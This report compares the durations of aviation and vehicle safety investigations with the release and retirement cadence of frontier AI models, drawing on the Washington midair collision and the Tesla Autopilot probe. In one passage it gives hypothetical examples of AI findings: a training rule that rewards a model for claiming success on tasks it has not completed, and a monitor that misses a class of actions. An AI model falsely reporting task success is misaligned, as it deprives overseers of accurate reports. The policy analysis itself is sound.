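# Safety investigation timescales and the release cadence of frontier AI models

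## How long investigations take and how often AI models are replaced

An investigation board is a public body that finds the causes of accidents and recommends changes to prevent more of them. It is independent of the regulator and the operator, and it does not assign legal blame. The best-known example is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation, road, rail, marine, pipeline and commercial spaceflight accidents. The NTSB cannot make rules or bring enforcement cases. It relies on its findings and recommendations, so it matters whether they still apply when they are published.

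Aircraft types fly for decades, so an accident investigation usually finishes while the type is still in service. AI models have much shorter lives. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three of the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models, release new flagships every few months, while a major accident investigation often takes one to two years. An investigation board might publish its report on a model after the developer had replaced it several times. How much that matters depends on which parts of an investigation take the most time, how often new models are released, and how long the old ones stay in use.

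### The stages of an investigation

Every NTSB investigation follows the same general process, which the agency describes in *The Investigative Process*. It begins when someone notifies the agency of an accident and its managers decide whether to launch. The phases overlap, so investigators who are waiting for log books can already be analysing the weather. International aviation investigations follow Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that established the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. The country where the accident happened appoints an investigator-in-charge and notifies the other states entitled to take part, which send their own representatives and advisers. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots, charts this sequence in *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026).

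Site work is the most visible stage of an investigation and one of the shortest. AIN's *A glimpse at how NTSB conducts investigations* (2007) put it at 7 to 20 days, less than a tenth of the whole. After that, the work moves to offices, suppliers and laboratories. Specialist groups divide up the work. For the January 2025 midair collision near Washington, the NTSB set up groups for engines, aircraft systems, air traffic control and several other subjects, according to Fortune's *The NTSB will investigate the Washington D.C. plane crash. Here's how* (2025). The agency also relies on "parties", which are outside organisations, often including the manufacturer and the airline, that lend it technical experts. Party members must have such expertise and report directly to the agency, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Accident* page. An AI board would probably need a similar arrangement, since few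 people outside a developer know how its models work. It would then depend on the company under investigation for part of its evidence.

The preliminary report comes out about 30 days after the accident. It sets out the facts established so far and gives no finding of cause. In its *Media Resources*, the NTSB warns journalists not to use those facts to speculate about the cause, because they are only part of the evidence investigators will gather.

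In the analysis phase, specialists reconstruct the sequence of events and write a draft that describes the accident and proposes a probable cause. Under Annex 13, the investigating state then sends the draft to the other participating states for comment. At the NTSB, the five Board members vote on the probable cause, the recommendations and any changes to the staff draft (NTSB, 2024), but only in larger cases. Of the 1,436 investigation reports in the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the Board adopted 18, and office directors approved the rest under delegated authority. The final report states the causes, the contributing factors and the full set of recommendations.

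The NTSB can issue recommendations at any point in an investigation. It designates one "urgent" when the Board judges that it needs immediate attention to avoid imminent loss of life from a similar accident, as it did for 14 of its 131 recommendations in 2025. An urgent recommendation can still take months. After a Learjet with a landing gear fault left the runway at Scottsdale, Arizona, on 10 February 2025, the NTSB issued its urgent recommendation on the landing gear on 27 October, eight and a half months later, while the investigation was still open.

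### Targets and actual durations

The investigating state must send ICAO a preliminary report within 30 days of an accident and publish the final report within 12 months "if possible", according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*. If the final report takes longer, the state must publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident, describing its progress and any safety issues found. The state can keep the preliminary report confidential. IFALPA notes that the state must pass on facts that directly affect safety as soon as it has them.

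States tend to meet the deadline for preliminary reports and miss the one for final reports. The airline association IATA observed in the Oman Observer's *IATA calls for timely accident reports to boost aviation safety* that the investigation boards of India, the United States and South Korea all produced their preliminary reports on time after recent major accidents. But IATA also calculated in September 2025, according to FlightGlobal, that 43% of commercial aviation accidents and incidents from 2018 to 2023 still had no final report, though all of them had happened more than a year and a half earlier.

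The NTSB aims to finish investigations in 12 to 24 months and tells the families of aviation victims to expect 18 to 24. Its average rose from 19 months in 2016 to 22 months in 2020, according to Government Accountability Office figures reported in Government Executive (2023). Two large recent investigations took slightly less time than the 2020 average. Alaska Airlines flight 1282, a Boeing 737-9, lost a door plug in flight on 5 January 2024, and the Board finished its investigation on 24 June 2025, 17.6 months later. The containership *Dali* brought down Baltimore's Key Bridge on 26 March 2024, and the Board voted on that case on 18 November 2025, 19.8 months later.

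Investigations spend much of this time waiting in a queue. US law requires the NTSB to list the investigations that have overrun and explain why. At the end of 2025 it listed 16 that had passed 12 months. It gave "prioritization of resources" as the only reason for 11 of them, technical complexity for four, and both for one. The agency handles more than 1,300 new domestic cases a year, and its staff shrank from 445 in fiscal 2024 to 416 in September 2025, according to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). So 22 months is a poor guide to how long it takes to find a cause. A well-staffed board with few cases could arguably be much faster, although the four complex cases suggest that staffing would not remove every delay.

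### Release and retirement dates

The table below lists the three developers' flagship models in 2025 and 2026. A flagship is the general-purpose model at the top of a developer's widely available range, which excludes smaller models and special versions for coding, voice or images. Retirement means the developer withdraws the model from users, whether or not it keeps the weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine what the model does).

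| Model | Release | Days since previous flagship | Retirement from the developer's own service |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | |
| GPT-4.5 (preview) | 27 Feb 2025 | – | announced 14 Apr 2025 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 48 | 11 Dec 2026 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 113 | 11 Dec 2026 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 Nov 2025 | 98 | 1 Apr 2027 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | 28 | no date yet |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | 84 | no date yet |
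| GPT-5.5 | 24 Apr 2026 | 50 | no date yet |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 Jul 2026 | 76 | no date yet |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sep 2026 | 56 | no date yet |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 Nov 2026 | 75 | no date yet |
| **Anthropic** | | | |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | – | 15 Jun 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 83 | 5 Aug 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 Nov 2025 | 88 | 22 Jan 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 96 | not before 5 Feb 2027 |
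| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr 2026 | 70 | not before 16 Apr 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 | not before 28 May 2027 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 12 | not before 9 Jun 2027 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 Sep 2026 | 84 | not before 1 Sep 2027 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 Nov 2026 | 69 | not before 9 Nov 2027 |
| **Google (to mid-October 2026)** | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 Jun 2025 | – | not before 16 Oct 2026 |
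| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 18 Nov 2025 | 154 | 9 Mar 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 19 Feb 2026 | 93 | no date by mid-October |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 Oct 2026 | 236 | no date by mid-October |

The OpenAI release dates come from OpenAI's *Changelog*, except that of GPT-6.2 Astra, which comes from the community-kept table at endoflife.date. The OpenAI retirement dates come from OpenAI's deprecations list. The Google dates come from Google's release notes and, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from Google Cloud. The Anthropic release dates are less exact because Anthropic's *Model deprecations* doesn't list them. The 2025 dates are the ones in the models' identifiers, which can be days or weeks before public release. The 2026 dates are estimates, set one year before each model's earliest retirement date, assuming the same gap as for Fable 5.2.

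The median interval between flagship releases is 75 days at OpenAI, 76.5 at Anthropic and 154 at Google. Pooling all 20 intervals gives about 80 days, or 2.6 months. The choice of flagships makes little difference at Anthropic, where counting only the Opus line, which continued with Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 after Fable appeared, gives 70 days. Google's longer figure is based on only three intervals, and its cheaper Flash line had much more frequent releases, with four versions between 19 May and 2 September 2026.

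Model versions stay in service far longer than they remain the newest. Opus 4.1 was available for 12 months and Opus 4 for about 13. OpenAI will withdraw GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026, after 16 months and almost 20 months respectively. GPT-4, released in March 2023, lasted until October 2026. Previews can have much shorter lives. Google shut down the Gemini 3 Pro preview after 111 days. Retirement dates also vary by platform. GitHub (2026) removed GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 from its Copilot coding assistant on 17 February 2026, almost ten months before OpenAI's retirement date for GPT-5 and more than five months before Anthropic's for Opus 4.1.

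Developers give notice before retiring a model, at least six months at OpenAI for generally available models and 60 days at Anthropic. OpenAI allows a shorter period where safety or compliance concerns require it, and this exception could easily apply to a model that has just caused a serious incident. A retired model can still be preserved as evidence. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that the company has committed to preserving the weights of its models and did so when it retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026. But Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models. After the retirement date, an investigator would need the developer's cooperation or a legal power to run the model.

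### Names, versions and unreleased models

A model version is one fixed set of trained weights, but a developer can move a product name from one version to another. OpenAI's "chat-latest", for instance, points to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI released or updated it five times between 5 May and 7 October 2026. If a user reports that "chat-latest" did something harmful in June, an investigator who tests it in November will be testing a different model.

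Even when investigators request a model by its version number, they may get answers from a different version. On 8 October 2026, eight weeks after releasing Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google began automatically routing requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. In March, Google had likewise redirected requests for Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A model's behaviour can also change while its name and weights stay the same, because other software sits between the user and the model. In September 2026 OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images, and advised customers to rerun their evaluations. To reproduce an incident, an investigator needs the exact model version, the surrounding software as it was at the time of the incident, and the logs. Someone at the company hosting the model has to save these, whereas in aviation the wreckage preserves much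 of the equivalent evidence.

Lists of releases leave out internal-only models, which a developer runs for research or testing but has not released. OpenAI's changelog, for example, has a GPT-6.1 Sol and a GPT-6.1 Terra but no GPT-6.1 Astra, so a count of its public flagships skips from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. Internal-only models matter to investigators because an accident can happen during internal testing, where no outsider sees it and no public release date helps date it. Also, when a board opens a case on the newest public model, the developer may already be testing its successor, so the public count understates how far the company's development has progressed.

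### How many successors by publication

If an investigation takes T months and a developer releases a flagship every r months, the number of successors by the time of publication is about

N ≈ T / r

The table applies this to the durations above, with r = 2.5 months for OpenAI and Anthropic and 5.1 for Google.

| What the board publishes | T (months) | Successors at OpenAI or Anthropic | Successors at Google |
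|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary report on time | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Urgent recommendation in the Learjet case | 8.5 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Final report on ICAO's target | 12 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Final report on Alaska 1282 | 17.6 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| Final report at the NTSB's 2020 average | 22 | 8.8 | 4.3 |

Over a long period, the count strictly depends on the mean interval rather than the median, but the two are close. The mean and median are 70 and 75 days at OpenAI, and 68 and 76.5 days at Anthropic.

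If o3 had caused a serious accident on the day of its release, 16 April 2025, and a board had taken as long to investigate it as the NTSB took to investigate Alaska 1282, the board would have published its report on 4 October 2026. By then OpenAI had released seven successors (GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra), about as many as the formula predicts.

Yet o3 was still in service that day, and companies that had built it into their software could go on using it for another ten weeks. A finding about o3 alone would therefore still have had a little practical value. The time a model has left in service is the first thing the ratio leaves out, and for version-specific findings it is the better figure to compare with T. A 17.6-month investigation would have come too late for Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 even if the accident had happened on release day. A 12-month investigation of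 Opus 4.1 would have ended on the day Anthropic retired it.

The ratio also counts every successor as a new system, though a developer may train seven successors with largely the same methods, put them behind the same safeguards and have the same teams test them. If the accident was caused by something they share, all seven may have the same fault, and a large N makes the finding more urgent. Whether this happens in practice is an empirical question, and answering it requires a way to classify both the investigation time and the findings.

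### Five delays and four objects of a finding

The time between an event and a published finding divides into five delays:

- Detection delay runs from the event to the moment when someone able to act recognises it as an incident. For an airliner crash it is close to zero. A model's misbehaviour can go unnoticed for weeks, and if investigators start the clock only when they learn of it, T leaves that time out.
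- Notification delay runs from recognition to the moment when the investigating body learns of the incident.
- Access delay runs from then until investigators have what they need: the site and the recorders in aviation, the model version, logs and staff in AI.
- Analysis delay is the time they take to work out what happened and why, including the time a case waits for a free investigator.
- Review delay runs from the finished draft to publication, and covers comments from the parties, the board's vote and any security or legal checks.

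Where stages overlap, as they do at the NTSB, their delays cannot be added together, and only the time that holds up publication counts. Separating the delays matters because the proposed remedies address different ones. A preliminary report or an urgent recommendation lets a board publish something before it has finished the analysis. A rapid-response team, with investigators ready to start on site within days or weeks, shortens the wait for access. None of these measures helps detect incidents sooner.

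An AI finding can concern the model version, the training method, the safeguards around the model, or the organisation. A finding about the version might be that this set of weights gives dangerous instructions when a request takes a certain form. A finding about the training method might be that a scoring rule rewards a model for claiming success on tasks it has not completed. Investigators might also find that a monitor misses a whole class of actions, which is a safeguard failure, or that nobody in the organisation had the authority to stop a test. Findings about the version are version-specific and lose most of their use when that version is retired. The other three kinds are general findings, and hold for later models for as long as the developer keeps the method, safeguard or practice in question.

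In the Alaska Airlines case, the NTSB found both a fault in one aeroplane and wider failings in how Boeing built its aeroplanes and how it was regulated. Four bolts were missing from the aeroplane's door plug. The NTSB also found that Boeing's instructions for removing parts were too complex, and that its training of factory workers and its measures against manufacturing defects were inadequate, as was oversight by the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. Fixing the bolts on that aeroplane would have required no investigation. The 19 new recommendations that the NTSB sent to Boeing and the regulator after 17.6 months addressed the wider failings.

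## The staged investigation of the 2025 Washington midair collision

On 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with a regional jet flying as American Airlines flight 5342, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard both aircraft died. The NTSB finished its investigation in just under a year, well below its average, and published what it knew in stages. The case shows how much a safety board can usefully publish after six weeks and which parts of its work take a year.

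| Date | Days after the collision | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 31 Jan 2025 | 2 | The regulator temporarily bans most helicopters from the river near the airport |
| 11 Mar 2025 | 41 | The NTSB publishes its preliminary report and two urgent recommendations |
| 14 Mar 2025 | 44 | The regulator permanently closes part of the helicopter route |
| 30 Jul to 1 Aug 2025 | 182 to 184 | The NTSB holds a public hearing |
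| 27 Jan 2026 | 363 | The Board votes on the probable cause and 50 new recommendations |
| 17 Nov 2026 | 657 | Senators announce a partial deal on a bill to carry out the recommendations |

### The first six weeks

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which also runs the airport's control tower, acted first, imposing a temporary ban on 31 January. The ban exempted medical, police, air defence and presidential flights, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. Its latest version was due to end on 31 March.

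By the time the preliminary report came out on 11 March, investigators had the data from both aircraft's recorders and could reconstruct the last minutes almost to the second. The helicopter was flying along the river on Route 4, a helicopter route whose maximum altitude there was 200 feet. It was at 278 feet when it hit the jet, which was about to land on Runway 33, a secondary runway. The helicopter crew had twice told the controller that they had the jet in sight. But their cockpit recording suggested that they might have missed parts of two messages: the word "circling", which would have told them that the jet was turning towards a different runway, and an instruction to pass behind it. A few minutes earlier, the helicopter's two pilots had read out different altitudes, 300 and 400 feet, and neither had mentioned the difference. One controller was handling both helicopters and aeroplanes.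 The NTSB set out these facts without ranking them or saying which had caused the collision.

The NTSB issued the two urgent recommendations the same day in a separate ten-page document, *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic* (2025). The first asked the FAA to prohibit helicopters on a stretch of Route 4 whenever aeroplanes were landing on Runway 33 or taking off from it in the opposite direction. The second asked for an alternative route, because police, Coast Guard and government helicopters still needed a way past the airport. AIN (2025) called issuing urgent recommendations in the middle of an investigation an unusual step for the board.

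Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy, whose department includes the FAA, accepted both recommendations within hours, according to Capital News Service (2025). Three days later the FAA (2025) announced that it was closing that stretch of Route 4 permanently, whichever runway was in use, and on 2 May the NTSB closed the first recommendation as exceeded. The FAA replied to the second recommendation on 26 March, saying it would work with others on a new route, and the NTSB kept that recommendation open until the work was complete.

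The FAA had already cleared most helicopters from the river with a temporary ban before the urgent recommendations came out. The recommendations helped make that ban permanent when it had less than three weeks left to run.

### How an urgent recommendation works

A board can issue an urgent recommendation before it knows the cause of an accident because it only has to show that a serious danger exists and will continue unless someone acts. To state a cause, investigators have to explain why this helicopter hit this jet. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told senators in *Written Testimony on NTSB Preliminary Report* that the agency need not wait for a probable cause if the facts demonstrate "an intolerable risk to safety".

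Much of the evidence in the Washington investigation was simple geometry. Investigators used the FAA's own charts and aerial imagery to work out that a helicopter at 200 feet over the river's east bank would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal descent to Runway 33. The gap would be smaller if the helicopter strayed from the bank or the jet came in slightly low.

They also counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024, or about 13 a day, when a commercial aeroplane and a helicopter near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. In 85 cases they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Data going back to 2011 showed that at least once a month, an aeroplane's pilots received an automatic instruction on how to avoid a nearby helicopter. None of this depended on the wreckage or the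 crews' actions that night, so later findings about the accident were unlikely to overturn it.

All of this evidence also existed before the accident. The detection delay was years for the hazard, though not for the crash. The FAA refused a regional supervisor's request in 2023 to reduce traffic at the airport, and did not move the helicopter route after a similar near miss in 2013, according to AP's *Investigators say deadly midair collision near DC followed years of ignored warnings* (2026). The nearest equivalent in AI would be a developer's logs of minor incidents. A board with access to those logs might be able to show that a danger was continuing before anyone could explain why the model behaved as it did.

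Under *49 USC 1135*, the Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing to each NTSB recommendation within 90 days, stating whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it. A reply that accepts any of it must include a proposed timetable. The department's policy, DOT (2026), shortens the deadline to 30 days for urgent recommendations. This duty applies to the Secretary, so an AI company would have no similar duty to answer a board unless lawmakers created one.

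The NTSB issued 14 urgent recommendations in 2025, about 11% of its total. Three went to SEPTA, the Philadelphia area's transit authority, after one of its trains caught fire on 6 February. The NTSB issued those three on 30 September, almost eight months later. By then, four more fires had broken out in the same type of railcar, two of them after SEPTA's first attempts to reduce the risk. As in the Learjet case, "urgent" described how soon the recipient should act. The board could act quickly after the Washington collision because the evidence was already in databases.

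### The door plug accident

The response to the Alaska Airlines accident of 5 January 2024 followed a similar pattern. The next day, the FAA grounded 171 Boeing 737-9s fitted with the same kind of door plug until their operators had inspected them. On 24 January it approved an inspection procedure that let the aeroplanes return to service, and said it would not let Boeing expand production of the 737 MAX family until it was satisfied with the company's quality control. The NTSB published its preliminary report on 6 February. Investigators had worked out that the four bolts were missing before the flight from where the door plug was damaged and where it was not.

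A month after the accident, operators had inspected most of the fleet and investigators knew what had physically gone wrong. The Board took another 16 and a half months to reach its findings on the wider failings at Boeing and the FAA. Because the aeroplanes were already grounded, the Board had little left to request in an urgent recommendation.

In both cases, immediate protection depended on a regulator that could close airspace or ground a fleet within a day or two. The NTSB has no such power, and neither would an AI board designed like it. A regulator or the developer would have to be able to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model.

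### What the rest of the year added

The NTSB held a public hearing from 30 July to 1 August 2025, with 33 hours of testimony. A hearing collects evidence and does not produce recommendations, but this one revealed a change in the FAA's position on ADS-B. Aircraft with ADS-B Out broadcast their position, and aircraft with ADS-B In can receive those broadcasts and show pilots where other aircraft are. In November 2024 the FAA had told the NTSB that its ADS-B rules were adequate and that it would not pursue more. At the hearing, a senior FAA official said the agency supported requiring ADS-B In wherever aircraft must already carry ADS-B Out.

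The Board voted on the final report on 27 January 2026. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (NTSB, 2026) lists the FAA's failings first in its probable cause. The FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach, had not regularly reviewed its routes and had not acted on earlier recommendations. The probable cause also includes the air traffic system's heavy reliance on "visual separation", in which pilots keep clear of other aircraft by eye; the helicopter crew's failure to do this effectively; the workload in the tower; and the Army's failure to make its pilots aware of possible altimeter errors. The Board made 33 new recommendations to the FAA, eight to the Army and nine to other bodies.

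The March report already contained many of the facts, and the extra ten months let investigators connect them. They concluded, for instance, that without the word "circling" the helicopter crew expected the jet to pose no threat, and that the instructor pilot reported the jet in sight without positively identifying it.

The investigation also ruled out explanations that had looked plausible, such as a staff shortage. It was known in March that one controller had been covering two positions, and the tower was below its target staffing level. But the NTSB found that enough people were on duty for the supervisor to staff the positions separately. The supervisor had been in that role for more than two hours without a break and was probably less alert as a result, so the Board recommended limits on how long supervisors can work without relief. If it had guessed at a cause in March, it might well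 have asked for more controllers instead.

Some of the recommendations needed new experiments. The jet's collision-avoidance system worked as designed, but it suppresses instructions to climb or descend when an aeroplane is close to the ground. In simulations of the accident, a newer system with a lower altitude cut-off reduced the risk of collision by more than 90%. *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* (Ryan, 2026) reports that other simulations showed ADS-B In could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact.

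The final recommendations were also much broader. In March the board had asked for changes to one stretch of one route, but in January it asked the FAA to change the design rules for all helicopter routes and then check every existing route against them. The March recommendation is closer to a finding about one version of an AI model, and the January one to a general finding.

Several of the organisations involved acted before the vote. In April 2025 the Army ordered checks of its aircraft's transponders, the devices that broadcast their identity and position. The FAA cut arrivals at the airport from 36 to 30 an hour and, in November 2025, finished a nationwide audit of helicopter charts. That month Sikorsky, which makes the Black Hawk, warned operators about altitude errors when the helicopter carries certain external equipment. All three organisations were parties to the investigation,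 so they could learn of problems long before the final report. An AI developer that took part on the same terms could likewise change its next model during the investigation.

After the vote, the NTSB took about three more weeks to publish its final report. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, gave senators the full analysis section on 12 February because staff were still formatting the report and the agency planned to release it on the 17th.

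### Do early facts fix a wrong story?

The main objection to publishing early is that people will build a story from partial facts and keep believing it after better evidence arrives. The preliminary report on Air India flight 171 is probably the best-known recent test of this objection.

The flight, a Boeing 787, crashed seconds after taking off from Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 260 people, 19 of them on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) published its preliminary report 30 days later, on 12 July. It stated that just after take-off, the switches controlling fuel to the two engines had moved from "run" to "cutoff" about a second apart. It also paraphrased one exchange from the cockpit recording, in which one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel and the other replied that he hadn't. The AAIB did not identify the speakers, publish a transcript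 or say why the switches had moved.

Many commentators concluded that one of the pilots had moved the switches deliberately. Within a week, the Wall Street Journal reported that US officials' early assessment pointed towards the captain. The AAIB urged the press and the public not to draw conclusions, and Homendy, whose agency was assisting the investigation, called the media reports premature and speculative. The captain's father took the matter to India's Supreme Court, where the judges told him in November 2025 that nobody could blame his son and that the preliminary report had not done so.

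The objection has some force here because the AAIB chose which exchange to describe, and a single exchange about the fuel, without names or context, was bound to make people speculate. But the story about the captain came from officials speaking to a newspaper. The AAIB could not have prevented that by staying silent, and leaks would then have been the only source.

The early facts were also useful to other airlines. The report mentioned a 2018 FAA bulletin about the locking mechanism on such switches, and two days after the report came out, India's aviation regulator ordered airlines to inspect them. The AAIB also said it had no recommended actions at that stage for operators of the 787-8 or its engines.

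Boards reply to the objection by keeping analysis out of their preliminary reports, as Homendy reminded senators in the Washington case. This protects the report's accuracy, but it can't stop readers from supplying their own analysis. In March, for example, the NTSB reported that one set of the helicopter's altitude data was invalid, and that it did not yet know whether the problem had affected other systems. In July, aviationnews.eu's *U.S. Army Helicopter in Washington Crash Flew Too High* (2025) blamed a "faulty altimeter".

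The final report blamed altimeter errors that were within design limits but that the Army had not adequately explained to its pilots. The NTSB's case page, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, includes a recommendation to the Army about the error possible in an "otherwise airworthy" altimeter. The early story was right that the crew's instruments could have misled them about their height, but it pointed to repairing a faulty altimeter, when pilots instead needed to know about a normal error and allow for it.

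Waiting for the final report might not have helped much, because false accounts can persist even after it is published. In November 2026, ten months after the Board's vote, Funk (2026) wrote for AP in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* that the helicopter had flown without ADS-B Out because of security concerns. The NTSB had found that the transponder was on but failed to broadcast ADS-B because it was set up wrongly at installation. It had also found that a working broadcast would not have improved the information available to the jet's crew or the controller. On this evidence, early publication does some harm to public understanding, but delaying publication would do little to prevent it.

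### The delay after the report

The ADS-B In recommendation has a much longer history than the investigation. The NTSB told the FAA in February 2008 that the technology would contribute immediately and substantially to safety. Congress ordered the FAA in 2012 to begin writing a rule requiring ADS-B In in some busy airspace by 2020, but repealed the order in 2018. The NTSB recommended the technology again in 2021, for air tours and small passenger operators, after two sightseeing aeroplanes collided in Alaska. The FAA declined that recommendation in 2023 and again in 2024.

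After the Washington collision, the Senate passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, before the Board had voted. The House passed a competing bill, the ALERT Act, in April 2026. The two chambers had still not reconciled the bills on 27 July, when Homendy urged Congress to end what *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation* (Shepardson, 2026) described as a months-long standoff. The Army released its own investigation in October, and its findings of "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management" put more pressure on the negotiators, according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026).

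On 17 November 2026, Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell announced that the two sides had agreed to require ADS-B In on airliners and other civilian aircraft. They had not yet settled the rules for military aircraft, although one of the aircraft that collided was a military helicopter. Cruz said he believed Congress could pass the bill before the end of the year.

This partial deal came almost ten months after the Board's vote, a wait nearly as long as the investigation. At their recent pace, OpenAI and Anthropic would each release about four flagship models in that time. A faster investigation would not have shortened the wait. The problem also extends beyond this bill. At the end of 2025, the NTSB considered the FAA's response to 60 of its open recommendations unacceptable.

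The FAA took three days to carry out the recommendation to close part of Route 4, but the one on ADS-B In is still pending. This is largely because the FAA could close the route by changing its own chart, whereas requiring ADS-B In means making the owners of many aircraft, including the armed forces, install new equipment. An AI developer can change a safeguard on its own servers without asking anyone, so it could act on a finding about that safeguard within days. A recommendation that every developer adopt the same safeguard might need a law, and could remain pending for as long as the one on ADS-B In has.

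## The Tesla Autopilot investigation, during which the software kept changing

Tesla can change the software in its customers' cars remotely, much as an AI developer can change a model on its servers. This makes the US investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, a useful precedent for investigating an AI model that its developer keeps updating. Autopilot uses neural networks to help steer, brake and control speed, but the driver must supervise it at all times.

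The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a regulator, ran the investigation. If it finds a safety defect, it can seek to force the manufacturer to recall the vehicles, whereas an investigation board could only recommend a recall.

The Autopilot case has gone through three types of investigation by NHTSA's defects office. The office starts with a "preliminary evaluation" of a suspected defect. If the evidence warrants more work, it moves to an "engineering analysis", with vehicle tests and a deeper study of the data. After a recall, it can open a "recall query" to find out whether the remedy worked.

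| Date | Days after opening | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 13 Aug 2021 | 0 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation |
| 12 Oct 2021 | 60 | NHTSA asks Tesla about software updates related to the inquiry |
| 8 Jun 2022 | 299 | NHTSA upgrades the case to an engineering analysis |
| 16 Oct 2023 | 794 | NHTSA begins going through its concerns with Tesla |
| 12 Dec 2023 | 851 | Tesla files a recall of 2.03 million cars, with a software update as the remedy |
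| 25 Apr 2024 | 986 | NHTSA closes the case and opens a recall query |
| Early Dec 2026 | about 1,940 | NHTSA has still published no result of the recall query |

The recall came 28 months after the investigation opened. At their recent pace, OpenAI and Anthropic would each release about 11 flagship models in that time.

### How NHTSA investigated changing software

NHTSA opened the case because Teslas on Autopilot had repeatedly hit emergency vehicles stopped at the scene of earlier accidents. Within two months it asked Tesla about updates meant to help the cars detect emergency lights in low light, as NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022) records. It also asked whether Tesla would file a recall for the update and, if not, on what "technical and/or legal basis", according to Teslarati. Manufacturers must notify NHTSA when they find a safety defect, but a company that fixes one through a routine update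 may leave no public record of the defect.

That update might have made NHTSA's answer obsolete if the agency had asked only whether Autopilot could recognise emergency vehicles. But from the start NHTSA also looked at how Autopilot kept drivers attentive, and this became the main subject. The case's title changed from "Autopilot & First Responder Scenes" to "Autopilot System Driver Controls".

NHTSA defined Autopilot as the simultaneous use of one feature that keeps a distance from the car ahead and another that steers within the lane, so any version of the software counted. It divided the crashes by date, according to *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). For 446 crashes between early 2018 and August 2022, investigators used video, data logs and the cars' event recorders. For another 510 reported over the following year, they relied mainly on Tesla's accounts, with logs and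 video for only some of them, and gave each assessment a confidence level. The two sets led to similar conclusions.

Investigators also asked Tesla for a history of its system changes and met its engineers to go through new releases. They sent questions to twelve other manufacturers and tested some of their cars, which gave them a comparison that didn't depend on the version of Autopilot. They limited their main conclusion to Autopilot's design "prior to Recall 23V838", the December 2023 recall.

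This approach can show that a problem persisted through many software versions. It is much worse at showing whether a particular update reduced it, because neither of NHTSA's two closing documents breaks down the crashes by version.

NHTSA had the same difficulty in a later case on Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system. In October 2024 it began investigating whether the system detects when glare, fog or airborne dust degrades its cameras' view. Tesla had started developing an update to this function in June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. In March 2026, 17 months into the case, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026). Tesla also said that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, so NHTSA suspected that some had gone unreported.

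Tesla estimated that the update, had it been installed at the time, might have affected three of the nine incidents NHTSA had identified. By that estimate, the other six were still relevant to the updated system. Someone investigating an AI incident could make a similar estimate by running the recorded incident on the model's successor.

### Which findings depended on the version

Some of the Autopilot findings applied only to the software in use at the time. An update could change how well a car detected emergency lights, as well as when and how often it warned the driver. A crash count also applies only to the versions in use when the crashes happened.

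The finding about driver attention was more durable. Autopilot checked for hands on the steering wheel, and drivers could pass that check without watching the road. In 11 of the emergency-scene crashes with detailed data, the cars detected hands on the wheel leading up to impact, yet no driver took evasive action between two and five seconds before it. Nine of the 11 cars gave no attention warning until the last minute before the crash. An update that only made the warnings more frequent could have left this weakness in place.

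In its comparison with other manufacturers, NHTSA also found that Autopilot resisted drivers who tried to adjust the steering, and switched its own steering off if they persisted. The other systems it tested let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves. The name "Autopilot" also suggested that the driver was not in control, whereas competitors generally used words such as "assist". NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined weak checks on the driver with a system that was easy to switch on and inspired confidence. NHTSA's closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2024), reports the resulting crash pattern "across all Tesla models and hardware versions".

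Tesla could have changed any of these features, including the name, at any time, but it kept them through years of updates, so the findings still applied.

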